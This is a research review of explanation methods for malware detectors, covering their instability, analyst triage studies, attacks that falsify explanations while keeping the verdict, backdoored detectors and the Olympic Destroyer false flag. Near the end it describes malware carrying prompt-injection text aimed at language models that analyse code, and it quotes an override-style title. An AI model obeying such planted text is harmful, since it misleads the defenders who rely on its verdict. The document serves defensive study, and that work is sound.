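Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, studied a detector for malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language that Windows administrators use. When they ranked the words of one malicious script by the size of their gradients, the top words came from the first lines, which only set up a secure network connection. They blamed the explanation for this result, whereas Demetrio and colleagues had blamed the detector for a similar one.

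Melamed and Caruana start from the same gap that Anders and colleagues exploited, which is that training controls a network's gradient only along the thin region that real data occupy. The gradient stays close to its random starting values in directions that lead away from that region, so two networks trained on the same data from different random starts should have almost unrelated gradients in those directions. For a simple two-layer network and data on a flat surface, Melamed and Caruana prove that the cosine similarity between these gradients is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ with high probability, where $\ell$ is the number of directions that lead away from the data. With 10,000 such directions, that is about 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that the gradients point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

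To fix this, they train several copies of the detector, discard words with unusually large gradients, and keep those whose gradients agree across the copies. For the PowerShell script, this picked out the commands that download text from a server, decode it and run it.

An analyst would much prefer the second list. But Melamed and Caruana judged that list by how well it matched what malware does, and they don't report deleting the words to see whether the score fell. If their detector had learned to associate the opening lines with malware, the first list would have been the accurate one. The theorem is a good reason to distrust raw gradients, but it can't show what this particular detector used.

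### Eight lists for one detector

Bhusal and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector was a three-layer neural network with 135 features and an accuracy of 99.6 percent. Each method produced a list of the ten most relevant features for a set of malicious files. The printed lists make it possible to count how many features each method shares with integrated gradients:

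| Method | Feature ranked first | Features shared with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | average position of images | 10 |
| Gradient times input | lowest position of an end-of-file marker | 8 |
| SHAP | highest position of an image | 6 |
| GradientShap | highest position of a page box | 3 |
| Gradient | difference in the count of data streams | 1 |
| LIME | count of JavaScript items | 1 |
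| Occlusion | time zone of the creation date | 1 |

GradientShap averages gradients over randomly chosen anchors, and occlusion replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the score.

The eight methods form 28 pairs, whose ten-feature lists share 2.6 features on average, an intersection size of 0.26. In 16 pairs, the lists share at most one feature. Two random lists of ten from 135 features would share 0.74 on average, so agreement is close to chance for most pairs.

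Bhusal and colleagues write that the four gradient-based methods other than the plain gradient give similar rankings, but GradientShap shares only three features with each of the others. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT list the same features in the same order. Their agreement is weak evidence that the list is correct, because both methods compare the file with a reference input and may make the same mistakes.

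### Sanity checks on Android detectors

Security researchers were comparing explanation methods by 2020, when Warnecke, Arp and colleagues published *Evaluating explanation methods for deep learning in security*. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) report in *Position* that the study's criteria included accuracy, sparsity, completeness, efficiency and robustness. Here, an explanation is accurate if removing its highest-ranked features weakens the verdict, and sparse if a few features carry most of the relevance. Later papers cite the study for its finding that explanations of structured security data can be unstable. Bhusal and colleagues also cite it for evidence that LEMNA, a method designed for security data, may do worse than LIME and SHAP.

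Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, tested five methods on Android malware from five collections. Their detectors were random forests with 295 features, mostly function calls and permissions. Three of the methods gave these top-five lists for one app, with positive numbers for malware and negative numbers for benign:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
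| 1 | getSubscriberId, +0.023 | READ_SMS, −0.085 | READ_SMS, +0.255 |
| 2 | BOOT_COMPLETED, +0.018 | CHANGE_WIFI_STATE, +0.035 | SEND_SMS, +0.251 |
| 3 | getDeviceId, +0.013 | SEND_SMS, −0.030 | setContentView, +0.224 |
| 4 | READ_SMS, +0.011 | getLine1Number, +0.026 | getMetrics, +0.215 |
| 5 | addView, −0.011 | getLastKnownLocation, −0.025 | sendTextMessage, +0.215 |

READ_SMS is the only feature on all three lists. It counts as evidence of malware on the LIME and LEMNA lists, but as evidence that the app is benign on the SHAP list. An analyst reading the LEMNA list would probably suspect text-message fraud, while one reading the LIME list would look for theft of the phone's identifiers.

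Average agreement across all five methods was below 0.3 on every dataset. Fan and colleagues measured it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists. For lists of equal length, this equals the intersection size. Two of the methods, Anchor and LORE, give rules instead of ranked lists, and LORE's rules for malware detection contained only about three features on average. If all three appeared in another method's top ten, the coefficient would still be only $2\times3/13$, or 0.46. Anchor's and LORE's rules also often refer to features that the app lacks. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the format of the explanations.

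Fan and colleagues then tested whether each method gives consistent explanations when the classifier barely changes. They trained nearly identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and explained the same apps with each. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, so roughly one feature in seven changed. The other three methods scored below 0.6, and LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. In one case, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app not call the function that sends texts, while its rule for the 100-tree forest required that it did.

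Fan and colleagues also compared explanations for apps from the same malware family with those for apps from other families. In one collection of 36 families, LIME's top-five lists had an average similarity of 0.84 within a family and 0.23 between families. For SHAP, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. They concluded that small changes could easily alter nearly all the methods' explanations, but they did not search for such changes. Two apps from one family can differ a lot, and it may be correct for the detector to treat them differently.

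These results are dated in some respects, since the apps are from 2010 to 2018 and the detectors were simple by current standards. But LIME and SHAP are still widely used, and newer work on Windows malware has found a reason for some of the instability.

### How duplicate features divide the credit

Many features of a Windows program carry overlapping information. For example, packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, changes the frequencies of its bytes, how random they look and how many readable strings the program contains. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) works out how this overlap affects the expectation version of the Shapley value, which uses the average score given the features already known.

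As before, two features that always occur together each get half the credit, even if the detector uses only one of them. With $m$ features that all reveal one another, each gets an equal share:

$$\phi_j=\frac{f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)]}{m}$$

Among $m$ identical features, only the first to be added changes the expected score, and each comes first in $1/m$ of the possible orders. If the file's score is 0.9 and the average is 0.5, the feature the detector uses gets a credit of 0.4 on its own, 0.2 with one duplicate, and 0.1 with three. With three duplicates, another feature with a credit of 0.15 would outrank it, although the detector would be the same.

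The credit an explanation gives to a feature that the detector ignores can change sign when the data change. If a detector uses only one of two features, the unused feature's credit is half the difference between the average score of files that share its value and the average score of all files. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.5, the credit is +0.15. In another collection, where the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, the credit is −0.15.

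Mohseni and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates on EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features from Windows programs. They used XGBoost and a similar detector, LightGBM. In one LightGBM test with 20 features and an exact copy of each, the total credit of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half, and the copies received 2.26. Accuracy did not change. In a larger series of tests with up to 100 added copies, the originals lost about 45 percent of their credit on average under LightGBM, although the formula predicts a loss that approaches 100 percent as copies are added. Under XGBoost, the originals lost 38 percent on average, but the results varied more, with some groups of features losing more than 80 percent and others gaining credit.

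The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but a decision tree can only use columns that existed when it was trained, so the detectors with copies must have been new ones. Their explanation of the results assumes that some trees used the copies, in which case SHAP would be right to credit those copies. The experiment shows that redundant features spread credit across the list, but not that SHAP credits features the detector didn't use.

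### Detectors that read graphs

Some newer detectors represent a program as a control flow graph, in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. A graph neural network classifies the program by passing information along the edges. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) built such graphs by observing programs as they ran. They evaluated the explanations for consistency as well as fidelity to the detector.

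Explaining these detectors also requires choosing which part of a large graph to show. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues compared two ways of extracting a subgraph, including a new one that aims for a more coherent structure. Suppose five edges have relevances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the analyst sees three. The three highest may lie in unrelated parts of the program. A rule that requires connected edges might instead show those with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The two displays would share only one of their three edges, although the relevance values are the same.

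The study reports that its framework gives reliable explanations. But a method that highlighted the program's entry point every time would be consistent without explaining anything. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) describes a companion method that matches the highlighted subgraphs to known patterns, so the analyst can compare them with something outside the detector.

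### The explainability paradox

Li and Gadyatskaya call the general problem "the explainability paradox" in the title of their position paper, but they don't define the term. They presumably mean that explanations should help people trust opaque detectors, but people have little reason to trust the explanations. They argue that many explanation methods are unstable, that explanations give attackers new routes, and that hardly anyone has checked whether explanations of malware match human judgement. They found no systematic user study of explainable malware detection. The only expert evaluation they found, by Bhusal and colleagues, used a single expert.

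The argument about human judgement is persuasive, but their evidence on instability is selective. They report that Fan and colleagues found stability below 0.5 for LEMNA, LORE and Anchor, but the original figure is 0.6, and they omit the scores of about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP. Their other evidence is stronger. In a 2023 study of methods that summarise a whole detector as a set of rules, they found that several of the methods had a stability of zero.

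They also treat instability and disagreement as one problem. If one method gives different lists for the same file and detector, the cause is often random sampling, and more samples may help. More samples would not make SHAP and integrated gradients agree, because the two methods define relevance differently. If two equally accurate detectors use different features, their explanations should differ.

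Li and Gadyatskaya want explanations to match what human experts would say and to be faithful to the detector. These aims conflict when a detector has learned a shortcut. If MalConv relies on file headers, an expert will think a faithful explanation looks wrong and will prefer one that highlights the malicious code, even though it hides the flaw. This conflict is closer to a real paradox than instability is, and better explanation software can't remove it because the flaw is in the detector.

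### What explanations have uncovered

Explanations can still help find such faults. Even if the exact role of the headers in MalConv's ordinary verdicts is unclear, Demetrio and colleagues used the attributions to find a weakness that they could confirm by experiment. According to Li and Gadyatskaya, the 2022 study *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* used explanations to investigate why detectors perform so well when the apps in a dataset come from inconsistent time periods. With such a dataset, a detector could succeed by recognising an app's age.

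The way researchers collect benign files can create similar shortcuts. In their survey, Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe how researchers often took benign files from Windows itself, so models could learn to recognise whether a file belonged to the operating system. A ranking of features can reveal this shortcut to an expert who knows that those features have nothing to do with harm.

Fan and colleagues add some positive evidence for LIME. For malware families that experts had analysed by hand, LIME's top features matched the main malicious behaviours. For a family that installs other apps, for example, it listed the permission to install packages. But all 295 features came from published work on malware, so almost any list would have contained something that sounded malicious.

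There is less evidence that explanations have helped to repair detectors. Bhusal and colleagues say that developers can use explanations to check for spurious features, and Melamed and Caruana expect a correct explanation to help developers adjust a mistaken detector, but neither paper reports repairing a malware detector and measuring the improvement. Demetrio and colleagues attacked MalConv but did not retrain it.

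Looking for shortcuts is also easier than triage. A developer can combine explanations from thousands of files, which averages out some random errors, and then test any suspicion on the detector. During triage, an analyst needs the right list for one file within minutes.

### Disagreement is a poor alarm

In the example that Noppel and colleagues printed, the attack on the DREBIN-based detector replaced seven of the ten features, leaving an intersection size of 0.3. Without an attack, the eight explanation methods on the PDF detector had an average intersection size of 0.26. An analyst who compared the attacked explanation with one from a different method might therefore see no more disagreement than usual.

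Suppose a security team raises an alarm whenever two methods share three or fewer of their top ten features. For the PDF detector, 22 of the 28 pairs of methods would set it off with no attacker present. If one file in 1,000 carried a red herring and files without one triggered the alarm at that same rate, the team would get about 785 false alarms per attack even if it caught every attack, so the alarm would hardly narrow the search.

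Comparing the lists of two versions of a detector has a similar problem. On files without the trigger, the tampered DREBIN-based detector kept 88 percent of the original top ten. LIME and SHAP kept about 85 percent when Fan and colleagues changed the number of trees in a forest by one to three. The comparison is rough because the detectors and explanation methods differ, but it suggests that ordinary retraining could change the lists as much as the backdoor did.

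A change in the usual level of agreement would be more informative. If integrated gradients and DeepLIFT normally give identical lists for a detector and suddenly share only four features, someone should find out why. Agreement doesn't rule out an attack, though, because Anders and colleagues misled the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a single tampered network.

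## What does a misleading explanation do to an analyst's work?

A misleading explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real infection or treat it as less serious than it is. No one appears to have measured how often this would happen. Interviews suggest that many analysts rely mainly on what they know about their own network when making decisions, which would limit the damage. But in a field test, some analysts justified their decisions by copying their software's output.

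### What an attacker gains after detection

A malware verdict protects an organisation only if a person or a program acts on it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, give the example of the US retailer Target, which lost its customers' card data to attackers in 2013. Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector raised an alarm, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's computers, get so many false alarms that most don't want software to make decisions that could interrupt the business.

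An attacker can still succeed after the detector flags a file if a false explanation convinces the team that the alarm is a mistake, or that a spying tool is only a nuisance. The attacker may also care more about copies elsewhere than about the detected file. An analyst who identifies the harmful component can search for it on every other machine, so hiding that component protects the rest of the operation. If the product quarantines files immediately, a false explanation helps the attacker much less, but it could still lead an analyst to restore the file or close the case without checking what the malware had already done.

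False alarms make the attacker's task easier. One analyst in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. As an illustration, suppose that real malware produces an alarming top-k list 80 percent of the time, and a false alarm does so 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alert is real:

| Share of alerts that are real | After an alarming list | After a harmless-looking list |
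|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 4 | 84% | 6.6% |

If both teams investigate anything above 5 percent, the first team would close the case after the list is swapped, but the second would not. The first team's analysts would be reasoning correctly from what they see, but they would wrongly assume that nobody had tampered with the list.

### One alert through triage

Suppose a company's detector flags the text-message malware SmsWatcher on an employee's phone, and the attacker has filled the explanation's top ten features with those of an advertising library and a weather service. In a talk on *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, their study of security practitioners, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) described the route such an alert takes. Detection tools send alerts to a SIEM, software that correlates and prioritises them, and people triage the resulting alarms.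 Confirmed cases go to remediation, then to forensics and reverse engineering.

The worst outcome is that the analyst dismisses the alert as a false positive. The nearest evidence comes from Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, where one lead analyst said that an inadequate description leaves people unable to confirm whether anything bad has happened. The researchers conclude that this uncertainty leads to inaction, though the descriptions were vague rather than false. Some evidence points the other way, because analysts who monitor networks for paying customers tend to report anything suspicious, for fear of missing something. The customer then has to decide what to do, perhaps with the same false explanation.

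An analyst who accepts that the app is malware may still assign it to the wrong family. Li and Gadyatskaya argue that researchers could miss the right family if its members receive very different explanations. Analysts have reported a related problem with loosely written detection signatures, which can leave them unsure what kind of malware triggered the alert. No one seems to have tested whether a manipulated explanation causes such mistakes.

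The harm to the clean-up is also still hypothetical. Vadillo and colleagues compare the situation to a medical system that makes the right diagnosis but gives the wrong reason, which could lead to the wrong treatment. On a phone, the team would probably uninstall the whole app, which works even if the explanation is wrong. But an app that reads texts may have collected login codes, and the team might not think to change the employee's passwords if they believed they had only removed an advertising library. On a Windows computer, where malware can install several components, the analyst might also remove the wrong one.

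Someone may then write a detection rule based on the decoy features. If the rule flags apps that contain both the advertising library and the weather service, and 1 percent of 20,000 harmless apps do, it produces 200 false alarms. The attacker can avoid the rule by choosing other decoys next time. SOC staff write many of their own rules, and Alahmadi and colleagues heard about one that relied on irrelevant features. It was meant to catch SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but it fired whenever a certain customer sold a "drop table", a piece of furniture whose name is also a database command. The team couldn't switch the rule off. This example shows the harm a bad rule can do, but it isn't evidence that a red herring has ever led to one.

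Following false leads also takes time. If each took ten minutes, 48 of them would fill an eight-hour shift. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that when an alarm comes without a usable reason, they have to research it or read the raw network data. A false reason could take up as much time or more, because the analyst starts in the wrong place.

The evidence for lasting distrust is somewhat better. One incident responder said he couldn't have "really high respect" for alarms from a product that did not show the reasons for them, and Alahmadi and colleagues link unexplained alarms to analysts who stop reacting. Explanations that repeatedly turn out to be wrong could plausibly have the same effect. An attacker might want this, in which case an obviously nonsensical explanation would work better than a believable one.

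A misleading explanation could also harm the detector. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend feeding analysts' judgements about false alarms back into machine-learning detectors to improve them. If a red herring leads an analyst to mark SmsWatcher as a false alarm, retraining on that judgement would lower the scores of similar apps, and the detector might miss the next one. A verdict-preserving attack could then become an evasion attack, though this too is only an argument.

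### What analysts say they rely on

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly in Britain and mostly in the security industry. Because the survey was anonymous, they don't know how many people took part in both. Eighteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that a human must take part in the preliminary analysis of alerts. Eleven agreed that they sometimes detect attacks through experience and intuition rather than alerts. More participants processed alerts based on their knowledge of normal network activity (58 percent) than on the severity rating (47 percent).

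The interviews give two examples of this knowledge. One team worried about a customer whose traffic had stopped on a Friday, until they realised that the customer had a different working week. Another investigated a large flow of data to an outside company and then learned that the customer had just bought that company. No list of features would have helped in either case. A false list might therefore do little harm to an analyst who first asks whose machine it is and what it normally does.

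However, an attacker could exploit the same habit. The 99 percent in the study's title comes from one lead analyst's estimate of false positives, but Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match their rule but are set off by something with a legitimate business reason, such as an outdated version of Java that a company keeps on purpose. If a false explanation made spyware look like a remote-support tool that the company uses, the analyst would have a familiar reason to close the case. Detailed knowledge of the network would then help only if the analyst checked whether anyone had installed that tool.

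Only two of the 20 survey participants used machine-learning tools, so the survey provides little evidence about how analysts treat attributions. The survey is also four years old.

### What practitioners think of explanations

Between November 2021 and September 2022, Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about explanations, for about an hour each. The participants included front-line analysts, team leaders and people who build security products. Eight did reverse engineering, seven worked on intrusion detection and four analysed alerts. The interviewers presented four kinds of explanation, adapted to each person's work. One highlighted the features that mattered most, the kind of explanation a red-herring attack manipulates. The others gave the detector's confidence, similar known examples, or relevant events from the file's history.

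Participants thought highlighted features could help them check whether a detector was working correctly. To handle an actual incident, they wanted more context, such as links to earlier events. Some worried that explanations could overload analysts or mislead them. Few named robustness against deliberate attacks as a key factor in choosing a tool, and most cared more about whether its classifications were correct. Buyers with these priorities would have little reason to notice an attack that leaves the verdict unchanged. But these are opinions about sample explanations, and people may behave differently when handling a real alert.

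Bhusal and colleagues came closer to real use, but they consulted only one malware expert. The expert, who had more than ten years of experience, looked at the eight feature lists for the PDF detector and immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. Yet the expert also found SHAP's list interesting, because it included a feature of the author field that they had never considered a sign of malware.

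Both reactions could help an attacker. An expert who keeps the lists that match their expectations will also accept a false list that matches them, and an unfamiliar decoy may look like a discovery. But a second expert, who reviewed explanations of suspicious system logs, objected at once that the top-ranked event in half the lists should not have been there. An experienced analyst can therefore spot an implausible feature, at least when they have time and a researcher is asking for their opinion.

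Researchers seldom ask how a misleading explanation affects an analyst's work. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) found that 58 percent of the studies they reviewed aimed to help the people who use a detector, but only 14 percent of cases included a user study.

### Twelve analysts and six alarms

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how analysts reason. In April 2025, the researchers gave 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking region six cases from that SOC's records. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and to write down why. They used their normal tools, which did not include an AI assistant.

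| Case | Correct decisions | Also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | 10 | 4 |
| Total, out of 72 | 60 | 23 |

Analysts were right in 83 percent of cases but gave a correct reason in only about 32 percent. The study's summary gives 22 correct explanations, although its case-by-case results add up to 23. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the alarm on the developers' traffic, but only one could say why. Some confirmed that it had just seemed normal. An attacker who could make an alarm seem normal might benefit from the same instinct.

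Two of the six cases, the control server and the PowerShell script, were real threats. In 24 decisions on these, analysts wrongly dismissed the threat four times and gave no answer once, although nobody had tampered with anything. Fewer than half of the 19 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. For the control server, some analysts wrote only the name of the alert or pasted in the SIEM's output. If that output had contained a false attribution, the decision would still have been right, but the false reason would have gone into the record, where whoever cleaned up the machine or wrote the next rule could have relied on it. A verdict-preserving attack might therefore do its damage after a correct triage decision, where a test of triage accuracy would miss it.

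The three best performers combined several log fields with the SOC's database of machines. Weaker performers looked at a single field or relied on earlier experience. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one of the weakest came from someone with more than ten years in IT. So a SOC can't assume that its senior staff would catch a false list.

Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have understood more than they managed to write in about five minutes per case. Their study is also inconsistent about the Windows connectivity checks. The main table lists the alarm as false, but a footnote lists it as true because that machine should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the 60 decisions counted as correct were wrong.

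Other studies of this kind are small. Moosmann and colleagues report that Kersten and colleagues (2024) gave four analysts ten alerts each, and that 36 of the 40 decisions were right. In a 2022 study, Eriksson and Grov asked ten SOC analysts to assess SHAP and LIME explanations, but no one had manipulated the explanations.

### If analysts ignore the list, and if they don't

How much a red herring matters depends largely on how often anyone uses the list. Suppose 1,000 alerts carry a false explanation. Let $u$ be the share in which the analyst uses the list, and $s$ the share of those in which the false list changes the decision. The attack then causes

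$$1000\times u\times s$$

extra mistakes. With $s=0.3$, that is 30 mistakes if analysts use one list in ten, and 240 if they use eight in ten.

The interviews suggest that $u$ is low, since experienced analysts seem to start from the network rather than the detector's reasons. But most of their SOCs had no attributions for them to rely on. Their habits could change quickly once every alert comes with a list of ten reasons.

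Evidence from outside security suggests that people rely on explanations. Li and Gadyatskaya describe an experiment on decision support for managing diabetes, in which explanations persuaded users to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their performance. A red herring that preserves the verdict is slightly different, because the advice ("this is malware") is right and the attacker wants the analyst to reject it. Li and Gadyatskaya also report that when explanation methods disagree, practitioners often choose their favourite. An attacker who knew a team's favourite would only have to manipulate that method's explanations.

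The risk is greatest if software acts on attributions by itself. For example, a rule might close an alert when none of the alert's top ten features is on a list of dangerous permissions. The rule uses every alert's feature list, so $u=1$. If the attack removes the dangerous permissions from nine in ten of these lists, the rule wrongly closes 900 of the 1,000 alerts. It also would not flag the same ten decoys appearing in a hundred consecutive alerts unless someone had programmed it to check for repetition.

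None of the studies above describes a SOC that closes alerts automatically based on attributions, and the SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues studied were wary of automation in general. A tool that explains alerts but leaves the decision to the analyst seems more likely. Participants in Mink and colleagues' study wanted tools that answer questions in ordinary language and connect an alert to past events. If such a tool relied on a false attribution, it would turn ten suspicious-looking feature names into a fluent paragraph about an advertising app, and the analyst would see fewer of the raw details that might raise suspicion.

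### When would an analyst notice?

Vadillo and colleagues offer a way to think about this. Among false explanations of a correct verdict, they single out those that are wrong for this input but still suit the class. For SmsWatcher, the difference might look like this:

| Features on the false list | Do they suit a malware verdict? | How an analyst might read them |
|---|---|---|
| intrusive advertising | yes | a nuisance app, low priority |
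| ordinary internet functions | no | a false alarm |
| meaningless names | no | a faulty explanation tool |

The advertising list is probably the hardest to recognize as misleading, because nothing about it conflicts with the verdict. The list of ordinary functions does conflict with a score of +0.99, but an analyst who notices the conflict may blame the detector, which may be what the attacker wants.

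Which false explanations will work also depends on the reader's expertise. In Vadillo and colleagues' framework, any false explanation can fool someone with no expertise. To fool a reader with medium expertise, the explanation must fit the visible input or the predicted class. A full expert will recognise a wrong explanation, so the attacker has to use an ambiguous one that is at least partly reasonable. These are definitions and arguments, which Vadillo and colleagues did not test on people.

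They list malware classification as an example of a task for users with no expertise, because the criteria behind the decision are hidden or unknown. That may describe a phone owner who reads a warning, but a professional analyst fits better in their category of partial expertise, where the false explanation only has to agree with what the person knows. An Android analyst knows what the permission to send texts means, but has probably never seen the app being classified.

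The framework also assumes that the person has their own explanation to compare with the model's. In triage, the analyst often reads the model's list before forming an explanation, and the list may then shape it. A team could reduce this effect by asking analysts to write down a first impression before they see the list, though this would add some time to every alert. Analysts who work for outside customers also have less information to check a false list against. Some of those whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed could not see the customer's network diagrams because these were classified, and others received only the logs that the contract covered.

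### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested manipulated explanations on working malware analysts. In 2024, Li and Gadyatskaya knew of no systematic study even with unmanipulated ones. Moosmann and colleagues later reviewed 55 user studies, but they were looking for research on whether analysts can explain their own decisions, so their review can't rule out a recent experiment with manipulated explanations.

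A suitable experiment would ask practising analysts to triage a mixture of real malware and harmless files that a detector had wrongly flagged. Without the harmless files, analysts could get a perfect score by escalating everything. Each malware file would appear in four versions, given to different analysts: with no explanation, an honest top-ten list, a harmless-looking false list, or a false list that suggested milder malware. The detector's verdict would always be "malware". Analysts would have about five minutes per file and access to their usual tools.

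The researchers would record whether each analyst dismissed, investigated or escalated the alert, which malware family they named, what clean-up they ordered and what detection rule they wrote. They should also log which other evidence the analyst opened, to see whether a false list led them to stop searching early. A questionnaire before and after the experiment could measure trust in the detector. Using old samples in an isolated system would keep the experiment away from live incidents, and the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which lists were false.

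The version without an explanation is essential. If analysts dismiss real malware equally often with no list, an honest list and a false list, they are ignoring the lists. If honest lists help and false ones hurt, the results would show how common attacks must be before explanations do more harm than good. Suppose analysts miss 17 percent of real malware with no list, 10 percent with an honest list and 34 percent with a false one. If a share $q$ of the lists is false, explanations still help on balance as long as

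$$10(1-q)+34q<17,$$

which means that fewer than about 29 percent of the lists are false.

The 17 percent figure matches the four wrong dismissals in 24 decisions that Moosmann and colleagues observed. The experiment would need about 100 decisions on real malware for each version, or 400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 17 to 34 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Forty analysts could make these decisions if each judged ten malicious files, plus the harmless ones, but the number needed is higher because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. Recruiting that many would be hard. Mink and colleagues took nearly a year to find 18, even though they advertised on social media and in analysts' forums, asked personal contacts, used a freelance marketplace and paid each participant $40.

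## Has anything like this been seen in real malware?

No documented case of malware built to steer a detector's attribution had been found by 4 December 2026, but attackers have done two similar things. In 2018, the makers of Olympic Destroyer forged part of a file so that it pointed investigators to another group. Since 2025, security companies have reported malware containing text addressed to the language models that now help to analyse code. Most of this text is meant to obtain a clean verdict or stop the analysis. In none of the cases described below did the attackers try to keep the malware verdict and change only the reasons for it.

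### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

A verdict-preserving attack does not cause a missed detection, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate it. Incident reports typically describe what the malware does and which servers it contacts, with little detail on which features led to a detector's verdict.

Malware can also contain harmless-looking material for many ordinary reasons. Malware authors hide malicious code inside real programs, reuse libraries, and add benign features to evade detectors. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes how Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through open-source packages, leaves a package's real library code in place as cover. A detector's explanation might then list features of that library even if the attacker never thought about explanations.

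In principle, an investigator could use the score to tell evasion from crowding out, since evasion lowers it and crowding out usually raises it. But this only works with the detector the attacker had in mind. If a decoy has a weight of +2.2 in the attacker's substitute detector and −0.3 in the investigator's, the investigator will think it was there for evasion. To be sure, they would need the right detector and explainer, a copy of the file without the decoys, and some evidence of what the attacker intended. A backdoor in the model would be even harder to recognise from the malware alone, since a trigger like the one in the DREBIN experiment would look like ten unused web addresses.

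Text addressed to a language model is much easier to find than an attack on attributions. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for the security company Cisco Talos, points out that such text has to be in plain text, so it is always detectable. The number of known cases depends partly on how easy they are to find, so we can't use it to judge how rare attacks on attributions are.

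### Olympic Destroyer

Olympic Destroyer attacked the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, the malware hit the Games' network, two resort hotels, a supplier of software to ski resorts, and the IT company Atos. One of its components was a wiper, a program that destroys files.

The false clue was in the wiper's Rich header, a block of metadata about the tools that built a Windows program. Investigators can sometimes use it to identify the author. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, ran the wiper through its similarity system. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, the company reported a 100 percent match with malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and no overlap with any other clean or malicious file it knew.

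Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, traced the header to earlier samples from Bluenoroff, which it treats as part of Lazarus. The wiping code looked similar too, since both programs overwrote files with zeros using a 4,096-byte block. But only the Bluenoroff program then renamed and deleted each file, so Securelist considered the code weak evidence of a connection, much weaker than the header.

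Kaspersky says that the match and similarities in the attackers' methods led its researchers to conclude tentatively that Lazarus was responsible. An investigation at an affected site in South Korea then found a motive and other details that didn't fit the group. The researchers rechecked each feature of the header by hand and found that the features didn't match the code. For example, a header might name a compiler from the 1990s while the code depends on functions that appeared ten years later.

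Kaspersky concluded on Securelist that someone had deliberately copied the header from the Bluenoroff samples. Another version of the wiper, uploaded to a multi-scanner service from France on 9 February, supported this conclusion. Kaspersky announced the forgery on 8 March, as Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) reported.

The forgery disguised who wrote the wiper without changing the verdict that it was malicious. (Security researchers also call identifying the culprit "attribution", but this has nothing to do with scores for features.) By Kaspersky's own account, the forgery worked for a while. Its researchers, writing on Securelist, could not fully establish the motive but were certain that the resemblance to Lazarus was intentional.

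A clue found only in one group's files is excellent evidence as long as nobody copies it. Suppose an investigator initially gives Lazarus a 10 percent chance of being responsible, and every Lazarus wiper has this header. If no one else ever uses it, the header settles the matter. If 2 percent of other attackers would forge it, the chance that Lazarus is responsible is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.02}\approx 85\%$$

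Even then, the investigator would usually be right to believe the header. Kaspersky's researchers found the forgery by comparing the header with a part of the file that the forger had not changed to match. A triage analyst could check a top-k list against the code in the same way, but Kaspersky's team had weeks, and rechecked the header only after evidence from outside the file made them doubt it.

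Even after the false culprit was ruled out, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the question of authorship open in March 2018, though Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had previously used some of the attackers' methods. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, cites a British government statement from October 2020 that blamed Russia.

### How a language model explains a verdict

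A language model analysing a suspicious file usually receives an instruction to act as a malware analyst, followed by the file's contents. Cohen explains that the model processes both as one text and can't reliably distinguish the instructions from the file. A sentence in the file can therefore act as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection.

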